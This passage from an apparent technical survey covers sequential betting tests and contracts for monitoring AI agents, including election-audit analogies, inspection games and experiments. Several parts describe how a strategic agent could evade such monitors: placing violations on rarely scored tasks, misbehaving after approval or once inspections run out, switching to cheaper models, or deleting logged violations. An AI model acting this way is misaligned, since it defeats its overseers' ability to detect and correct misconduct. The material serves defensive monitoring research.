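where L_t is 1 if the tester scores the round and 0 otherwise, and q_t is the known chance of scoring it. A recorded violation on a hard task counts as 1/0.18, or about 5.6 violations, and one on an easy task as 50. On average the weighting cancels the selection exactly, so the expected value of L_t·Y_t/q_t is the agent's actual chance of a violation, and the factor is at most 1 on average whenever the agent respects the limit.

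The tester may change q_t from round to round, and may base it on the type of task and everything recorded so far. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) specifies that q_t must not depend on the label the tester has not yet seen. A tester who looks at an outcome before deciding whether to score it breaks this condition.

Weighting slows the alarm somewhat. With a violation rate of 20% and the bet from the worked example, the alarm takes about 33 rounds if the tester scores every round. If the tester scores a random tenth of the rounds, it takes about 330 rounds when Skeptic bets only on the scored ones and about 360 with the weighted bet. The weighted bet takes longer because it treats each unscored round as clean, so Skeptic loses a little money on it. If every round has the same chance of being scored, Skeptic should therefore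 bet only on the scored rounds, without weights.

The cost is different for an approval test, in which Skeptic bets on good behaviour. If the tester scores a tenth of the rounds, one recorded violation counts as ten, and Skeptic has to bet little enough to survive a loss of that size. Xu and colleagues' limit on the stake is

λ ≤ 1/(1/q_min − θ),

where q_min is the smallest chance of scoring a round and θ is the violation rate that the test has to rule out. For θ = 0.20, the largest permitted bet gains 25% in each clean round under full scoring but only 2% per round when q_min is 0.1. An agent without violations then needs 228 rounds for approval instead of 21. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same effect in tests that choose which questions to put to a model. Very small sampling probabilities shrink the range of valid bets, so the tester should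 set a floor under them.

Above that floor, the same paper arrives at a rule that samples each question in proportion to √(m(1 − m)), where m is the predicted chance of success. If a tester applied this rule to violations, they would score a kind of task with a predicted violation rate of 20% four times as often as one with a predicted rate of 1%. An agent that knows these predictions could commit its violations on the kinds of task that are rarely scored. That wouldn't lower the expected weighted count, since each violation found there counts for more, but the tester would find violations less often and the evidence would become more erratic.

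### How election auditors do it

Election auditors face an opponent who may have tampered with thousands of results but can no longer change the paper ballots. A risk-limiting audit checks a random sample of these ballots by hand and continues until it finds strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until it has counted every ballot. If the reported winner lost, the chance that the audit confirms the result anyway is at most α, the risk limit.

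Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021), in *RiLACS*, run such an audit as a betting test.

1. A ballot for the reported winner, Alice, counts as 1, a ballot for Bob as 0 and an invalid ballot as 1/2. Alice won if the average over all ballots is above 1/2, so the null is that it is at most 1/2.
2. The auditor draws ballots at random without putting them back, and Skeptic bets on Alice before each draw.
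3. The price of each bet is the average that the remaining ballots would have if the election were a tie. If the auditor has drawn 100 of 1,000 ballots and 60 were for Alice, a tie leaves 440 votes for her among the other 900, so the price is 0.489 instead of 0.5.
4. The auditor confirms the result when Skeptic's wealth reaches 1/α.

Ville's inequality guarantees the risk limit. Officials may switch to a full hand count at any time and for any reason without increasing the risk.

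Fixed bets have the same weakness in election audits as they do against agents. BRAVO, the most widely tried method, bets on the reported vote shares. If Alice's reported share of 54% is correct, an audit with a 5% risk limit takes about 935 ballots on average. If she actually received 51%, she still won, but Skeptic's wealth tends to shrink, and more than three quarters of audits end in a full hand count. *ALPHA* (2022) lets the bettor learn from the ballots already inspected. Unlike BRAVO, it also works for sampling without replacement and for separate samples from different groups of ballots.

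The audit's security depends on officials fixing the ballots and the list that identifies them before they choose a seed in public, often by rolling dice. Anyone can run the same program on that seed and check that the auditors pulled the right ballots. In *SOBA* (2011), each random number between 0 and 1 corresponds to a row of the list, so 0.3127 in a list of 20,000 ballots gives row 6,254. If the ballot for that row is missing, the auditors treat it as a vote for the runner-up in every contest listed there, so losing ballots makes the reported result harder to confirm.

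The list itself may be corrupt. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) models the audit as a game in which, before the audit begins, an adversary inspects the physical ballots, divides them into batches, and chooses which to label and how. The auditor uses part of the risk limit for checking the list and looking for duplicate labels, and the rest for the votes. If the limit is 5% and each of the two checks uses 1%, 3% remains for the votes, so Skeptic's wealth would have to reach 33 instead of 20. If either check fails, the audit is inconclusive.

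### From ballots to an agent's log

An agent's past actions are as fixed as cast ballots if it can't edit the log. Before drawing the seed, the tester can seal a log of 1,000 actions by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters an entry. A human reviewer then checks actions the way a hand count checks ballots.

This removes the assumption about the agent's chance of a violation given the past. The null is now a statement about a finished list, for instance that at least 50 of the 1,000 entries are violations. All the randomness comes from the tester's draw, so it doesn't matter whether the agent planned its violations, reacted to earlier audits or knew the betting rule.

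Like the approval test, this kind of audit limits the chance of approving a bad log, not the chance of a false alarm. Weak evidence leads to more scoring. With α = 0.01, a bettor who stakes everything on clean entries can reject the null after 86 clean draws in a row. If 1% of the entries are violations, the chance of such a run is about 40%, and a single violation would bankrupt the bettor and force a review of the whole log. A bettor who tunes the bet to a 1% violation rate can survive some violations and needs fewer than 190 draws on average when that rate is correct.

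The analogy with election audits is weaker in other respects. Waudby-Smith and colleagues require a trustworthy paper trail, which exists because voters, rather than the counting machines, mark the ballots. An agent that keeps its own log has no such independent record, so the tester needs records from elsewhere, such as a bank's list of transactions. Those records still omit anything the agent did outside the systems that keep them. A recount can also correct an election before anyone takes office, whereas testers usually review a log after the damage is done. Approval of one log also covers nothing the agent does later, as with any approval followed by unobserved operation.

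### When the inspector has a strategy too

An inspection game is a model of an inspector with limited resources and a party that gains from breaking the rules. The theory grew out of arms control in the 1960s and now covers areas such as accounting and environmental surveillance. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) presents it as an extension of hypothesis testing.

A small example shows why the inspector randomises. The agent gains 1 from an unnoticed violation and loses 9 if the inspector catches it. The inspector loses 1 whenever it checks a round, 25 from an unnoticed violation, and 5 from a violation it catches, in addition to the 1 for checking. If the agent can predict the inspector's schedule, it violates in the unchecked rounds. If the inspector instead checks each round with probability 0.1, the agent gains nothing on average from a violation (0.9 × 1 − 0.1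 × 9 = 0).

If the inspector announces nothing, however, full compliance is not an equilibrium. An inspector who expected it would stop checking to save money, and the agent would then violate. In equilibrium, the agent violates in 5% of rounds, because at that rate checking and not checking cost the inspector the same, 1.25 per round.

If the inspector instead announces and commits to a plan to check slightly more than 10% of rounds, the agent expects to lose from any violation. It therefore complies, and the inspector's expected loss falls to about 0.1 per round. Avenhaus and colleagues call this leadership. The inspector publishes the probabilities but not the draws. The commitment must be credible, because once the agent complies, the inspector is tempted to skip the checks. A seed drawn in public, as in an election audit, lets outsiders confirm that the inspector kept to the plan.

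A fixed number of inspections is a problem if the agent can see when they run out. Von Stengel analyses a game in which the inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of periods and never learns what happened in the uninspected ones. Committing to the optimal random strategy can induce legal behaviour, but only while inspections remain. If an agent sees the inspector use the one check planned for a block of ten rounds, it knows that the rest of the block won't be checked. Deciding at random in each round, independently of the others, whether to check it avoids this problem, though the total number of checks then varies by chance. Randomly choosing which rounds to check from the log after the block has ended also works.

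These results assume that the inspector knows what the agent gains and loses. The betting bounds don't need that assumption, and they hold even for an agent that no penalty would deter.

### Violations the scorer misses

Even full scoring measures only what the scorer recognises. If a scorer finds a share s of true violations and wrongly flags a share f of clean rounds, an agent with a true violation rate r has a recorded rate of

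s·r + f(1 − r).

With s = 0.5 and f = 0, an agent that violates in 9% of rounds has a recorded rate of 4.5%, which is within a 5% limit. The mixture's bound on the excess still holds for the recorded violations, but the agent commits about 40 more violations per 1,000 rounds than the limit allows. False flags can also make an honest agent appear to exceed the limit. With s = 1 and f = 0.02, an honest agent with a rate of 4% has a recorded rate of 5.9% and will eventually set off the alarm.

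If the error rates are known and constant, the tester can correct for them. For example, if a scorer always misses half the violations and flags nothing else, the tester can set the limit on recorded violations at 2.5%. But many testers use a language model as the scorer, or judge, and its error rates can depend on what the agent does. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an analysis of three such judges that decided whether agents had completed web tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the runs, but 18% to 48% in the longest.

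Error rates measured on one agent may therefore be wrong for another. Ameur and colleagues used the same two error rates to correct the scores of four agents on a partly simulated benchmark. The corrected success rates were off by up to 24.5 percentage points on average, and the method never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Taking a majority vote over several of the judge's verdicts doesn't reliably help. If a judge is right 36% of the time on some type of run, a majority of three independent verdicts is right only 30% of the time.

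Ameur and colleagues recommend random human audits, which kept the largest bias below 0.3 percentage points. The judge gives an estimate m_t for every round, and a human checks the round with a known probability q_t. In place of Y_t, Skeptic then uses

m_t + (L_t/q_t)(Y_t − m_t).

With m_t = 0.1 and q_t = 0.1, this value is 0.1 if no human checks the round, 9.1 if a human finds a violation, and −0.9 if a human checks and finds none. Its average is the true chance of a violation even if the judge's estimate is poor, so a poor estimate slows the test but doesn't bias it. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) uses the same property, that partly checked evidence matches fully checked evidence on average.

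The theorem of Ameur and colleagues assumes a frozen agent with a constant success rate. They simulated 200 runs and checked the intervals after every episode up to the 3,000th. Their betting-based interval contained the true rate at every check in 99.5% of runs, compared with 53.5% for ordinary confidence intervals. Their calculation also extends to an agent that reacts, if the null hypothesis is that the chance of a violation, given the past, never exceeds a set limit, and if λ is at most the smallest q_t. Under that hypothesis, no round's bet has a positive expected gain.

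Human audits only replace trust in the judge with trust in the human reviewers. If the reviewers can't recognise a violation either, it is never counted in the test's wealth. AISI acknowledges this problem for a monitor it built to find cheating in its own evaluations. It tested the monitor against cheating that people had identified by hand, but treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because it may miss some cases.

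Singh's bounds likewise assume a trusted scorer and trusted records. They cover only rounds with a definite outcome, so an agent that can make rounds crash or time out may influence which rounds are covered. A cautious tester can apply the rule for missing ballots and count every round without a usable record as a violation, setting the limit rate high enough to allow for ordinary crashes.

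## Paying the agent so that gaming the test is unprofitable

A tester can also weaken an agent's motive for gaming a test by controlling what the agent earns from passing. If agents must pay to enter and the reward depends on the evidence in the right way, an agent that stays below the required standard cannot expect to profit, no matter how it bets or when it stops. But an agent that meets the standard until it collects its reward can still gain by misbehaving afterwards.

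### When a bluff pays

Suppose a drug trial costs a company $10 million, and the regulator approves 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) points out that whether this is a good test depends on how much approval is worth. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to get back only $5 million of its $10 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to get back $50 million, so running the trial earns it $40 million on average. If companies then tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective.

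Their remedy is a statistical contract. The tester publishes an entry cost C and a menu of reward formulas. The agent knows its own quality and decides whether to enter. If it enters, it picks a formula f, pays C, produces data Z and receives f(Z), which is never negative. In the drug example, f(Z) caps the company's profit. The null hypothesis is that the agent's quality is too low.

The agent's expected profit is E[f(Z)] − C. Entry is therefore unprofitable for every agent in the null exactly when, under every distribution in the null,

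E[f(Z)] ≤ C, or equivalently E[f(Z)/C] ≤ 1.

Since f(Z)/C is never negative, the second condition makes it an e-value. Conversely, any e-value multiplied by C is a reward that gives no agent in the null a positive expected profit. Contracts with this property are called null-deterring.

For a fixed prize R and a false-approval rate α, the condition becomes α ≤ C/R. For the $1 billion drug, the false-approval rate can therefore be at most 1%. Bates and colleagues also examined simplified versions of the approval rules of the FDA, the US drug regulator, assuming trials that cost $50 million. If approval is worth $10 billion and requires success in two trials, a company that submits a placebo loses $44 million on average. If success in either trial is enough, it gains $444 million on average.

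The tester doesn't need to know how many agents are in the null. Bates and colleagues prove that the contracts that deter null agents are exactly those with the best worst-case result for the tester. This is because, if almost every potential entrant is in the null, any contract that attracts null agents does more harm than good.

### Letting the agent choose the bets

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the contract to evidence that arrives over time. The agent now takes Skeptic's role and bets against the claim that its own quality is too low.

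1. The tester announces the entry cost, the permitted bets, the reward schedule and, if there is one, the tester's own rule for ending the contract.
2. The agent pays the entry cost.
3. Before each round, the agent chooses a stake in the light of past outcomes. The round then produces an outcome, which changes the reward.
4. After each round, the agent may stop.

With deferred rewards, the agent receives a single payment at the end, equal to R_t if it stops after round t. The contract is null-deterring exactly when R_t/C is an e-process, because the expected payment under the null must be at most C at every stopping time. The agent can freely choose its stakes and when to stop, because every permitted bet is fair or unfavourable to an agent in the null.

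However, the agent must not control the facts that make a bet fair. *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) considers normally distributed measurements, with the null hypothesis that the mean is zero or less. Suppose the agent reports a mean and a standard deviation, and the tester pays the likelihood ratio calculated from that report. If the true mean is 0 and the true standard deviation is 1, an agent that reports 1 and 0.5 receives on average about 403 times the entry cost. Ramdas constructs rewards that are fair to the tester at every noise level and also make the true mean the most profitable report.

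Some agents need money before the test ends, for example to fund the next stage of a trial. With incremental rewards, the tester pays in installments and can't take anything back, so the total paid can never fall. The test's wealth can fall, so the tester can't keep the total equal to it. Chugg and colleagues instead apply an adjuster, a formula that shrinks peak wealth to a fair value, and multiply the result by C.

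### A milestone schedule

The simplest adjusters pay fixed sums at milestones. Suppose entry costs 1, and the contract pays 5 when the agent's wealth first reaches 10 and another 50 when it first reaches 100. For an agent in the null, Ville's inequality limits the chances of these events to 1/10 and 1/100. The expected payout is therefore at most

5 × 1/10 + 50 × 1/100 = 1,

which is the entry cost. In general, a payment r at wealth a uses up r/a of the budget C.

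The null hypothesis in the earlier approval test is that the chance of a violation is at least 20% in every round. An agent with no violations collects 5 after 14 rounds and 50 more after 27, for a profit of 54 after its entry cost of 1. An agent that violates in exactly 20% of rounds reaches the first milestone in 8.4% to 10% of runs and the second in 0.84% to 1%, so on average it gets back 84% to 100% of its entry cost.

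The contract must pay for each milestone only once. An agent whose wealth has fallen from 10 to 2.5 has up to a 25% chance of reaching 10 again, and the calculation doesn't include a second payment.

The tester can also choose which strength of evidence to reward. The schedule above spends half the budget on each milestone, but the tester could instead pay nothing at the 10 milestone and 100 at the 100 milestone. Some smooth adjusters return part of the entry cost regardless of the data. For example, the formula ½√y, where y is the peak wealth, returns half the entry cost in the first round.

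A contract that deters bad agents may not attract good ones, particularly impatient ones. Chugg and colleagues simulated an agent with a 70% success rate, tested against the null hypothesis that its rate was at most 50%. When rewards lost 0.5% of their value each round, betting for the fastest growth in log wealth earned at least 98% of what the best adaptive strategy earned. When rewards lost 10% each round and most of the budget was on the last milestone, it earned only 63% of what the best strategy did, because larger bets gave the agent a better chance of an early payment. If rewards lose value fast enough, even a good agent can't expect to recover its entry cost.

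### Contracts for AI services

A client that buys answers from an AI provider usually can't see which model produced them. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies a provider that can use the good model it promised or secretly send requests to a cheaper one. In the simplest case, the client sees only whether each task passes or fails, and may leave after any task. Economists call this moral hazard, because quality depends on the provider's hidden choice instead of a fixed trait.

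Two natural payment rules fail because the client can leave. If the client pays only when every task has passed and leaves at the first failure, it never pays, so the provider does better with the cheaper model. If the client pays for each pass and leaves after the first one, it pays only once. On the leaderboard that Velasevic and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 61% of coding tasks at $27.03 per task, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 50% at $8.05. One pass therefore costs the provider about $44 on average with Opus and $16 with Sonnet. A higher price per pass doesn't change this $28 difference, because the provider receives the same single payment with either model.

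The proposed contract depends on a likelihood ratio M, the probability of the record under the cheap model divided by its probability under the good one. M is the wealth of a Skeptic who bets that the provider is using the cheap model. When the client leaves, it pays the provider a fixed sum B if M is at most 1 and nothing otherwise. For Opus and Sonnet, a pass multiplies M by 0.82 and a failure multiplies it by 1.28, so the provider gets paid if at least about 55.5% of tasks have passed.

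Their main theorem gives the smallest B that makes the good model at least as profitable as the cheap one, whichever permitted rule the client uses for leaving. For each leaving rule, B must be at least

(extra expected cost of the good model) / (total variation distance between the two records).

The required B is the largest of these values over all permitted leaving rules. The formula holds because the expected payment the agent loses by switching to the cheap model has to outweigh the savings, and that loss is at most B times the total variation distance. Paying exactly when M ≤ 1 achieves this maximum loss.

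If the client leaves after one task, the extra cost is $18.98 and the distance is 0.11, so B must be at least $173. For exactly 25 tasks, the minimum is about $1,100. A client that may leave at any point up to the 25th task must offer enough for the worst leaving rule. B is large because the models have similar pass rates, so a record is weak evidence of which one produced it. The theorem compares only the provider's two options and doesn't guarantee that honest service makes a profit.

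Under this rule, an honest provider that uses Opus has a 39% chance of going unpaid if the client leaves after one task. The client can instead pay whenever M is at most 1/α, which by Ville's inequality limits this chance to α. But if the client may leave after one task and α is 0.78 or less, the provider would choose the cheaper of these two models at any price. A single failure raises M only to 1.28, so the provider would get paid whether or not the task succeeds. Combining many tasks into one step, such as a month of use, lets M rise further before the client can leave.

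Velasevic and colleagues also give a version for a client that doesn't know how either model performs. The provider promises an average quality score, and the client bets that scores will fall short of it. If the expected score, given the past, never drops below the promised level, the provider goes unpaid with probability at most α. This guarantee relies only on the observed scores, but choosing B still requires knowing the performance and cost of both models.

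Their experiments are calculations based on synthetic examples and leaderboard figures, and they did not test a contract with a live provider. They designed one contract for up to 25 tasks to make a provider use Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also made every other Claude model on the leaderboard less profitable than Sonnet 4.5. In a synthetic example, however, a contract designed against one cheap model can fail to deter a provider from using another that is less accurate and more expensive.

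### Agents that switch during the contract

The theorem covers a provider that chooses one of two policies at the start, though either policy may react to past results. A provider that can switch between them has more options. In a contract for at most 25 tasks with Opus and Sonnet, 14 passes guarantee that M stays at or below 1, whenever the client leaves. After the 14th pass, the provider can use Sonnet for the remaining tasks without risking its payment. Opus takes 23 tasks on average to reach 14 passes, so switching usually saves little, but it saves more after a lucky start.

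The milestone contract has a bigger gap. An agent that behaves well for 27 rounds collects 55, and the contract does not deter it from violating in round 28. Chugg and colleagues assume the agent has a fixed hidden type, so its quality is the same in every round.

Null deterrence also holds for an agent whose quality varies, as long as its chance of a violation, given the past, never falls below 20%. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent whose chance of a violation drops below 20% while it earns the reward.

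The payments have to continue if they are to influence later behaviour. For example, the tester could charge the agent 2 for every recorded violation and pay it 0.10 in every round. An agent whose violation rate is at the 5% limit then breaks even. Any violation that gains the agent less than 2 is unprofitable, whatever happened earlier, so the agent can't benefit from timing its violations. This scheme requires that the tester keep scoring and that the agent be able to pay.

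*False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a limit on losses can distort incentives. It considers engineers who propose product changes that a company launches if they pass a noisy experiment. Suppose an engineer receives half of a launched change's long-run value but can lose at most 1, and the change is equally likely to gain or lose the company 10. If the change launches, the engineer expects to make 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2, although the change is worth nothing on average. In some cases with a very low limit on losses, no combination of a launch bonus and a share of the value guarantees the company any positive fraction of the profit it could make with full information. Fines on a monitored agent have the same weakness, because further violations cost the agent nothing once its deposit runs out. The tester has to stop the agent then.

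### What the agent has to value

All these contracts assume that the agent wants the payment and that the reward includes everything it gains from passing. Suppose entry costs 1 and an agent in the null has a 1% chance of passing. If passing also gives it access to a system worth 1,000 to it, entry has an expected benefit of 10 that is not part of the contract's reward. An AI model may also not care about money paid to its developer. The contract can then work only through the developer, and only if the developer can change the model's behaviour.

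Bates and colleagues show that a null-deterring contract also keeps out risk-averse agents in the null, because they value a gamble at no more than its average payout. But a risk-seeking agent might enter even if it expects to lose money.

Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, extend the error bounds to agents with any degree of risk aversion and to uncertain rewards. They also treat an agent's decision to enter as evidence about its product. Suppose a risk-neutral agent pays 10 for a chance to win 25 in a test with a 5% false-approval rate. It would enter only if it thought its product had at most a 63% chance of being ineffective, so at most 7.9% of approvals go to ineffective products. The calculation assumes that agents have accurate beliefs about the quality of their products and act on them.

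Several later papers relax other assumptions. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), agents with different private beliefs choose from a menu of test thresholds, costs and rewards. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), the agent chooses how much data to collect and pays for each observation. An agent whose product is worse than the baseline then runs the smallest trial allowed, so a tester should set a minimum size.

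In *Strategic Multi-Agent Resource Allocation via Statistical Contracts*, Chugg, Jordan and Ramdas (2026) consider several agents competing for one budget. Their contracts deter agents in the null from entering, even when the agents' data depend on one another, as they might for copies of the same model. A good agent can lose money by entering, because rivals whose evidence grows faster may take nearly the whole budget. The agents decide only whether to enter, and that decision doesn't affect the data they produce.

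None of these contracts protects against falsified data. Ramdas assumes that the tester can verify the experiment and calls strategic manipulation of data "arguably impossible to handle". Paying for good evidence also gives the agent more reason to falsify it. In the milestone contract, an agent that can delete its violations from the record pays 1 to enter and collects 55.

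## What experiments on AI systems have tested

Of six studies of betting tests for AI systems and interacting agents, only one used an opponent that knew the betting rule and saw the wealth. In that study, a mixture bet reduced violations by about two thirds, mostly by ending runs early. The other five examined behaviour that does not respond to the test, so they show how such tests perform in ordinary conditions but not how well they withstand an agent trying to evade them.

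### An opponent that saw the wealth

Singh ran the trial in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which language models use simulated software, in this case online banking software. The monitored agent was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. A second model, gpt-5.6-luna, acted as an outside controller, deciding before each task whether to try to make the agent commit a violation. About half of its attempts succeeded.

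The null hypothesis was that the chance of a violation in each task, given the past, is at most 5%. With α = 0.05, the alarm sounded when wealth reached 20 and permanently ended the run. Singh compared a fixed bet tuned to a 50% violation rate with a mixture of 24 bets tuned to rates from 8.8% to 96.2%. Each of 48 sequences of 24 tasks had four runs: one without a monitor, one with the fixed bet, one with the mixture, and a control run in which the controller never acted. In the monitored runs, the controller had access to the exact betting rule, the current wealth and the results of all earlier tasks.

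| | Violations per run | Most a perfect controller could expect | Runs stopped | Tasks performed per run | Violations per 100 tasks performed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 12.00 | 12.00 | 0 of 48 | 24.00 | 50 |
| Fixed bet | 4.71 | 5.92 | 38 of 48 | 16.69 | 28 |
| Mixture | 3.81 | 5.62 | 45 of 48 | 12.21 | 31 |
| Control, no attempts | 0 | 0 | 0 of 48 | 24.00 | 0 |

The mixture prevented 8.19 violations per run (95% confidence interval 7.04 to 9.35), but it also halved the number of tasks per run, to an average of 12.21. At the unmonitored rate of one violation every two tasks, that many tasks would have produced 6.1 violations, so shorter runs account for about 5.9 of the violations prevented. The other 2.3 were prevented mainly because the controller made attempts less often, in 68% of tasks under the mixture compared with 99% without a monitor. Under the fixed bet, it made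 attempts in 58% of tasks, and shorter runs and less frequent attempts prevented about equal numbers of violations.

The mixture let through 0.90 fewer violations per run than the fixed bet (interval 0.42 to 1.35) because it stopped runs sooner. But it let through slightly more violations per task performed.

An operator could also shorten the runs without a monitor by ending every run after 12 tasks. But that would also halve the work of honest agents, whereas neither monitor stopped any of the 48 control runs. The control runs are only weak evidence on false alarms because they contained no violations, so the wealth could only fall and an alarm was impossible. A proper test of the false-alarm guarantee would need an agent whose violation rate is close to 5%.

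Twenty-four tasks are also too few to test the theory of hidden misconduct. Singh's bound for the mixture allows an excess of about 12.4 violations here, more than the average of 10.8 that the controller achieved with no monitor. Computing the wealth directly gives tighter limits. The mixture's alarm always sounds by the sixth violation and the fixed bet's by the seventh, though the gap between these worst cases is much wider in long runs.

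### How capable the opponent was

A perfect controller would cause an expected 5.92 violations against the fixed bet and 5.62 against the mixture, a difference of only 0.30. The controller in the experiment caused 80% of that expected number against the fixed bet and 68% against the mixture. Most of the mixture's measured advantage may therefore come from this controller's mistakes, and a stronger controller could shrink it.

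In another of Singh's experiments, the model, again gpt-5.6-luna, had to infer from hints that were right 80% of the time whether an assessment was still going on. On average, the model put the chance that the assessment was over at 7% before it ended and 74% afterwards. When coin tosses replaced the hints, the averages were 14% and 49%.

In the eight unobserved tasks that followed approval, the model caused 2.07 violations per run with real hints and 1.41 with coin tosses. Some outcomes were missing, and counting all of them against the effect reduces the difference from 0.67 to 0.28, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.73.

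In simulated robot tasks, the same model correctly inferred that the tester had already approved the system and that nobody would inspect the later rounds. Two decisions later, it miscounted the clean rounds as 15 instead of 7 and no longer accounted for the approval being permanent.

Singh also asked a range of models which constant violation rate would produce the most violations after approval. In three studies, 18%, 25% and 43% of calls gave right or nearly right answers, all below the required 50%. Many of the failures were calls that returned no usable answer, so they are weak evidence of the models' ability. Two models, gpt-5.6-sol and grok-4.3, were right or nearly right in 83 of 84 calls each. Another, claude-fable-5-1, refused nearly every request and also declined to act as a controller.

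In the live trial, the opponent was a separate model from the one being monitored. The monitored agent, gpt-4.1-mini, had no information about the bets and no plan to evade them. This doesn't affect the theorems, which use only the record of violations and not who caused them. But the trial doesn't show whether a model would evade a monitor of its own accord, or whether it could do so while also carrying out its tasks. Neither model was among the strongest available in late 2026. Singh has not released the code or the records of individual runs, so other researchers can't yet reanalyse the trial.

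### Players who depart from equilibrium

A betting test can also monitor several agents for signs that one is exploiting the others or that some are colluding. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, bet against the null hypothesis that the agents are playing a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can expect to gain by switching to another action while the others keep their strategies.

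Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Skeptic opens an account for each player and each action that the player could take. After every round, he compares the payoff the player received with the payoff that action would have brought, and multiplies the account by

1 + λ(payoff of the alternative − payoff received),

where λ is between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, no alternative is better on average, so no account can be expected to grow. The alarm sounds when any account reaches m/α, where m is the number of accounts. With two players, two actions each and α = 0.05, this threshold is 80.

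Suppose some alternative would earn a player at least η more per round on average. If η is known, the best choice in the worst case is λ = η. If it isn't, Skeptic can spread each account evenly over all values of λ. The account for that alternative then reaches a threshold b after an average of at most

12(log b + log(4/η) + log(3/2))/η²

rounds. For b = 80, this is about 2,300 rounds when η = 0.2 and 10,200 when η = 0.1. The bound is loose, since a bettor who knew that η was 0.1 would need only about 875 rounds in the worst case, ignoring overshoot.

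Gauthier and colleagues assume that each round's actions are an independent draw from one fixed joint strategy. The false-alarm guarantee holds even without this assumption. If play in every round is an equilibrium given the past, no bet has a positive expected gain, even if the players move from one equilibrium to another. Detection depends on the assumption, because players who know the test can coordinate over time.

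In matching pennies, for example, play can be far from equilibrium given the past without the test ever detecting it. Two players each show heads or tails. The first earns 1 if the coins match, and the second earns 1 if they differ. Suppose they agree to cycle through heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–heads and tails–tails. The result of every round is then known in advance, and the loser could have won it by showing the other side. But each player wins half the rounds, and would also have won half by always showing heads or always showing tails. Over each cycle, every account is multiplied by (1 + λ)(1 − λ) = 1 − λ², so all of them shrink.

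The players in this theory act strategically towards one another but not against the test. The same is true of an extension to games whose state changes with the players' actions. The test in that extension checks whether the players follow a specified policy, such as traffic rules for self-driving cars.

### Systems that do not respond to the test

An early use of betting on language models was to check whether a model still behaves like an earlier version of itself. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, gave the same prompts to both versions and had a classifier score how toxic each answer was. The null was that the two sets of scores have the same distribution or, in a more tolerant version, that they differ by at most a chosen amount ε. A neural network trained on earlier batches picks a function φ with values strictly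 between −½ and ½. Each prompt then multiplies the wealth by

(1 + φ(old version's score) − φ(new version's score))/e^ε.

With ε = 0, this averages 1 if the scores have the same distribution. Richter and colleagues further trained each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to undo its safety training, saving ten altered versions along the way. With α = 0.05 and up to 2,000 answers, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer answers to detect more heavily altered versions. When it compared an unaltered model with itself, it raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs.

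Later studies looked for weaknesses within a single model. Zhou and colleagues used a betting test of the null hypothesis that every group of queries making up at least 5% of use has an average score at or above a set threshold. The auditor chooses each query based on earlier results.

Simulations with 448 difficult science questions tested an imaginary system whose accuracy was 25% to 40% in chemistry and at least 85%, the threshold, in biology and physics. An auditor that knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 questions. An auditor that had to learn where to look needed more questions, but did better than auditors that followed a plan fixed in advance.

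The fixed plans also often passed flawed systems. In this framework, a system passes when the evidence counts against a second null hypothesis, that the auditor's own strategy finds a failure. A weak auditor finds no failures, so a pass is correct for that audit but gives little information about the system.

The study of clinical notes used real errors. Human experts had checked 2,268 items that a language model extracted from 81 notes. The model agreed with the experts on 88% of items overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. It was below a threshold of 83% in 11 of the 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to sample the less accurate categories more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between accuracy and sampling frequency.

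Other tests apply to a single run of an agent. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) tests the null hypothesis that the current run will end in a correct answer. A second model, the verifier, scores each step. After each step, the evidence against the null is the probability of the scores so far among failed runs divided by their probability among successful runs.

This would be a fair bet if both probabilities were known. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from past runs, and errors in this estimate can cause extra false alarms if the threshold is 1/α. They therefore find the evidence's highest value in each past successful run and set a threshold that few of these peaks exceeded, with a margin for sampling error. For a total error rate of 5%, their settings require at least 116 past successful runs.

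The experiments tested the method with three agents on six sets of mathematics and general questions. The table gives the results on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%.

| Method | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score used directly | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on 1/α | 84% | 41% |
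| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold | 78% | 31% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |

Stopping runs that are likely to fail also saves computation. On competition mathematics problems, the method used 84% of the original tokens, while accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. The alternatives needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

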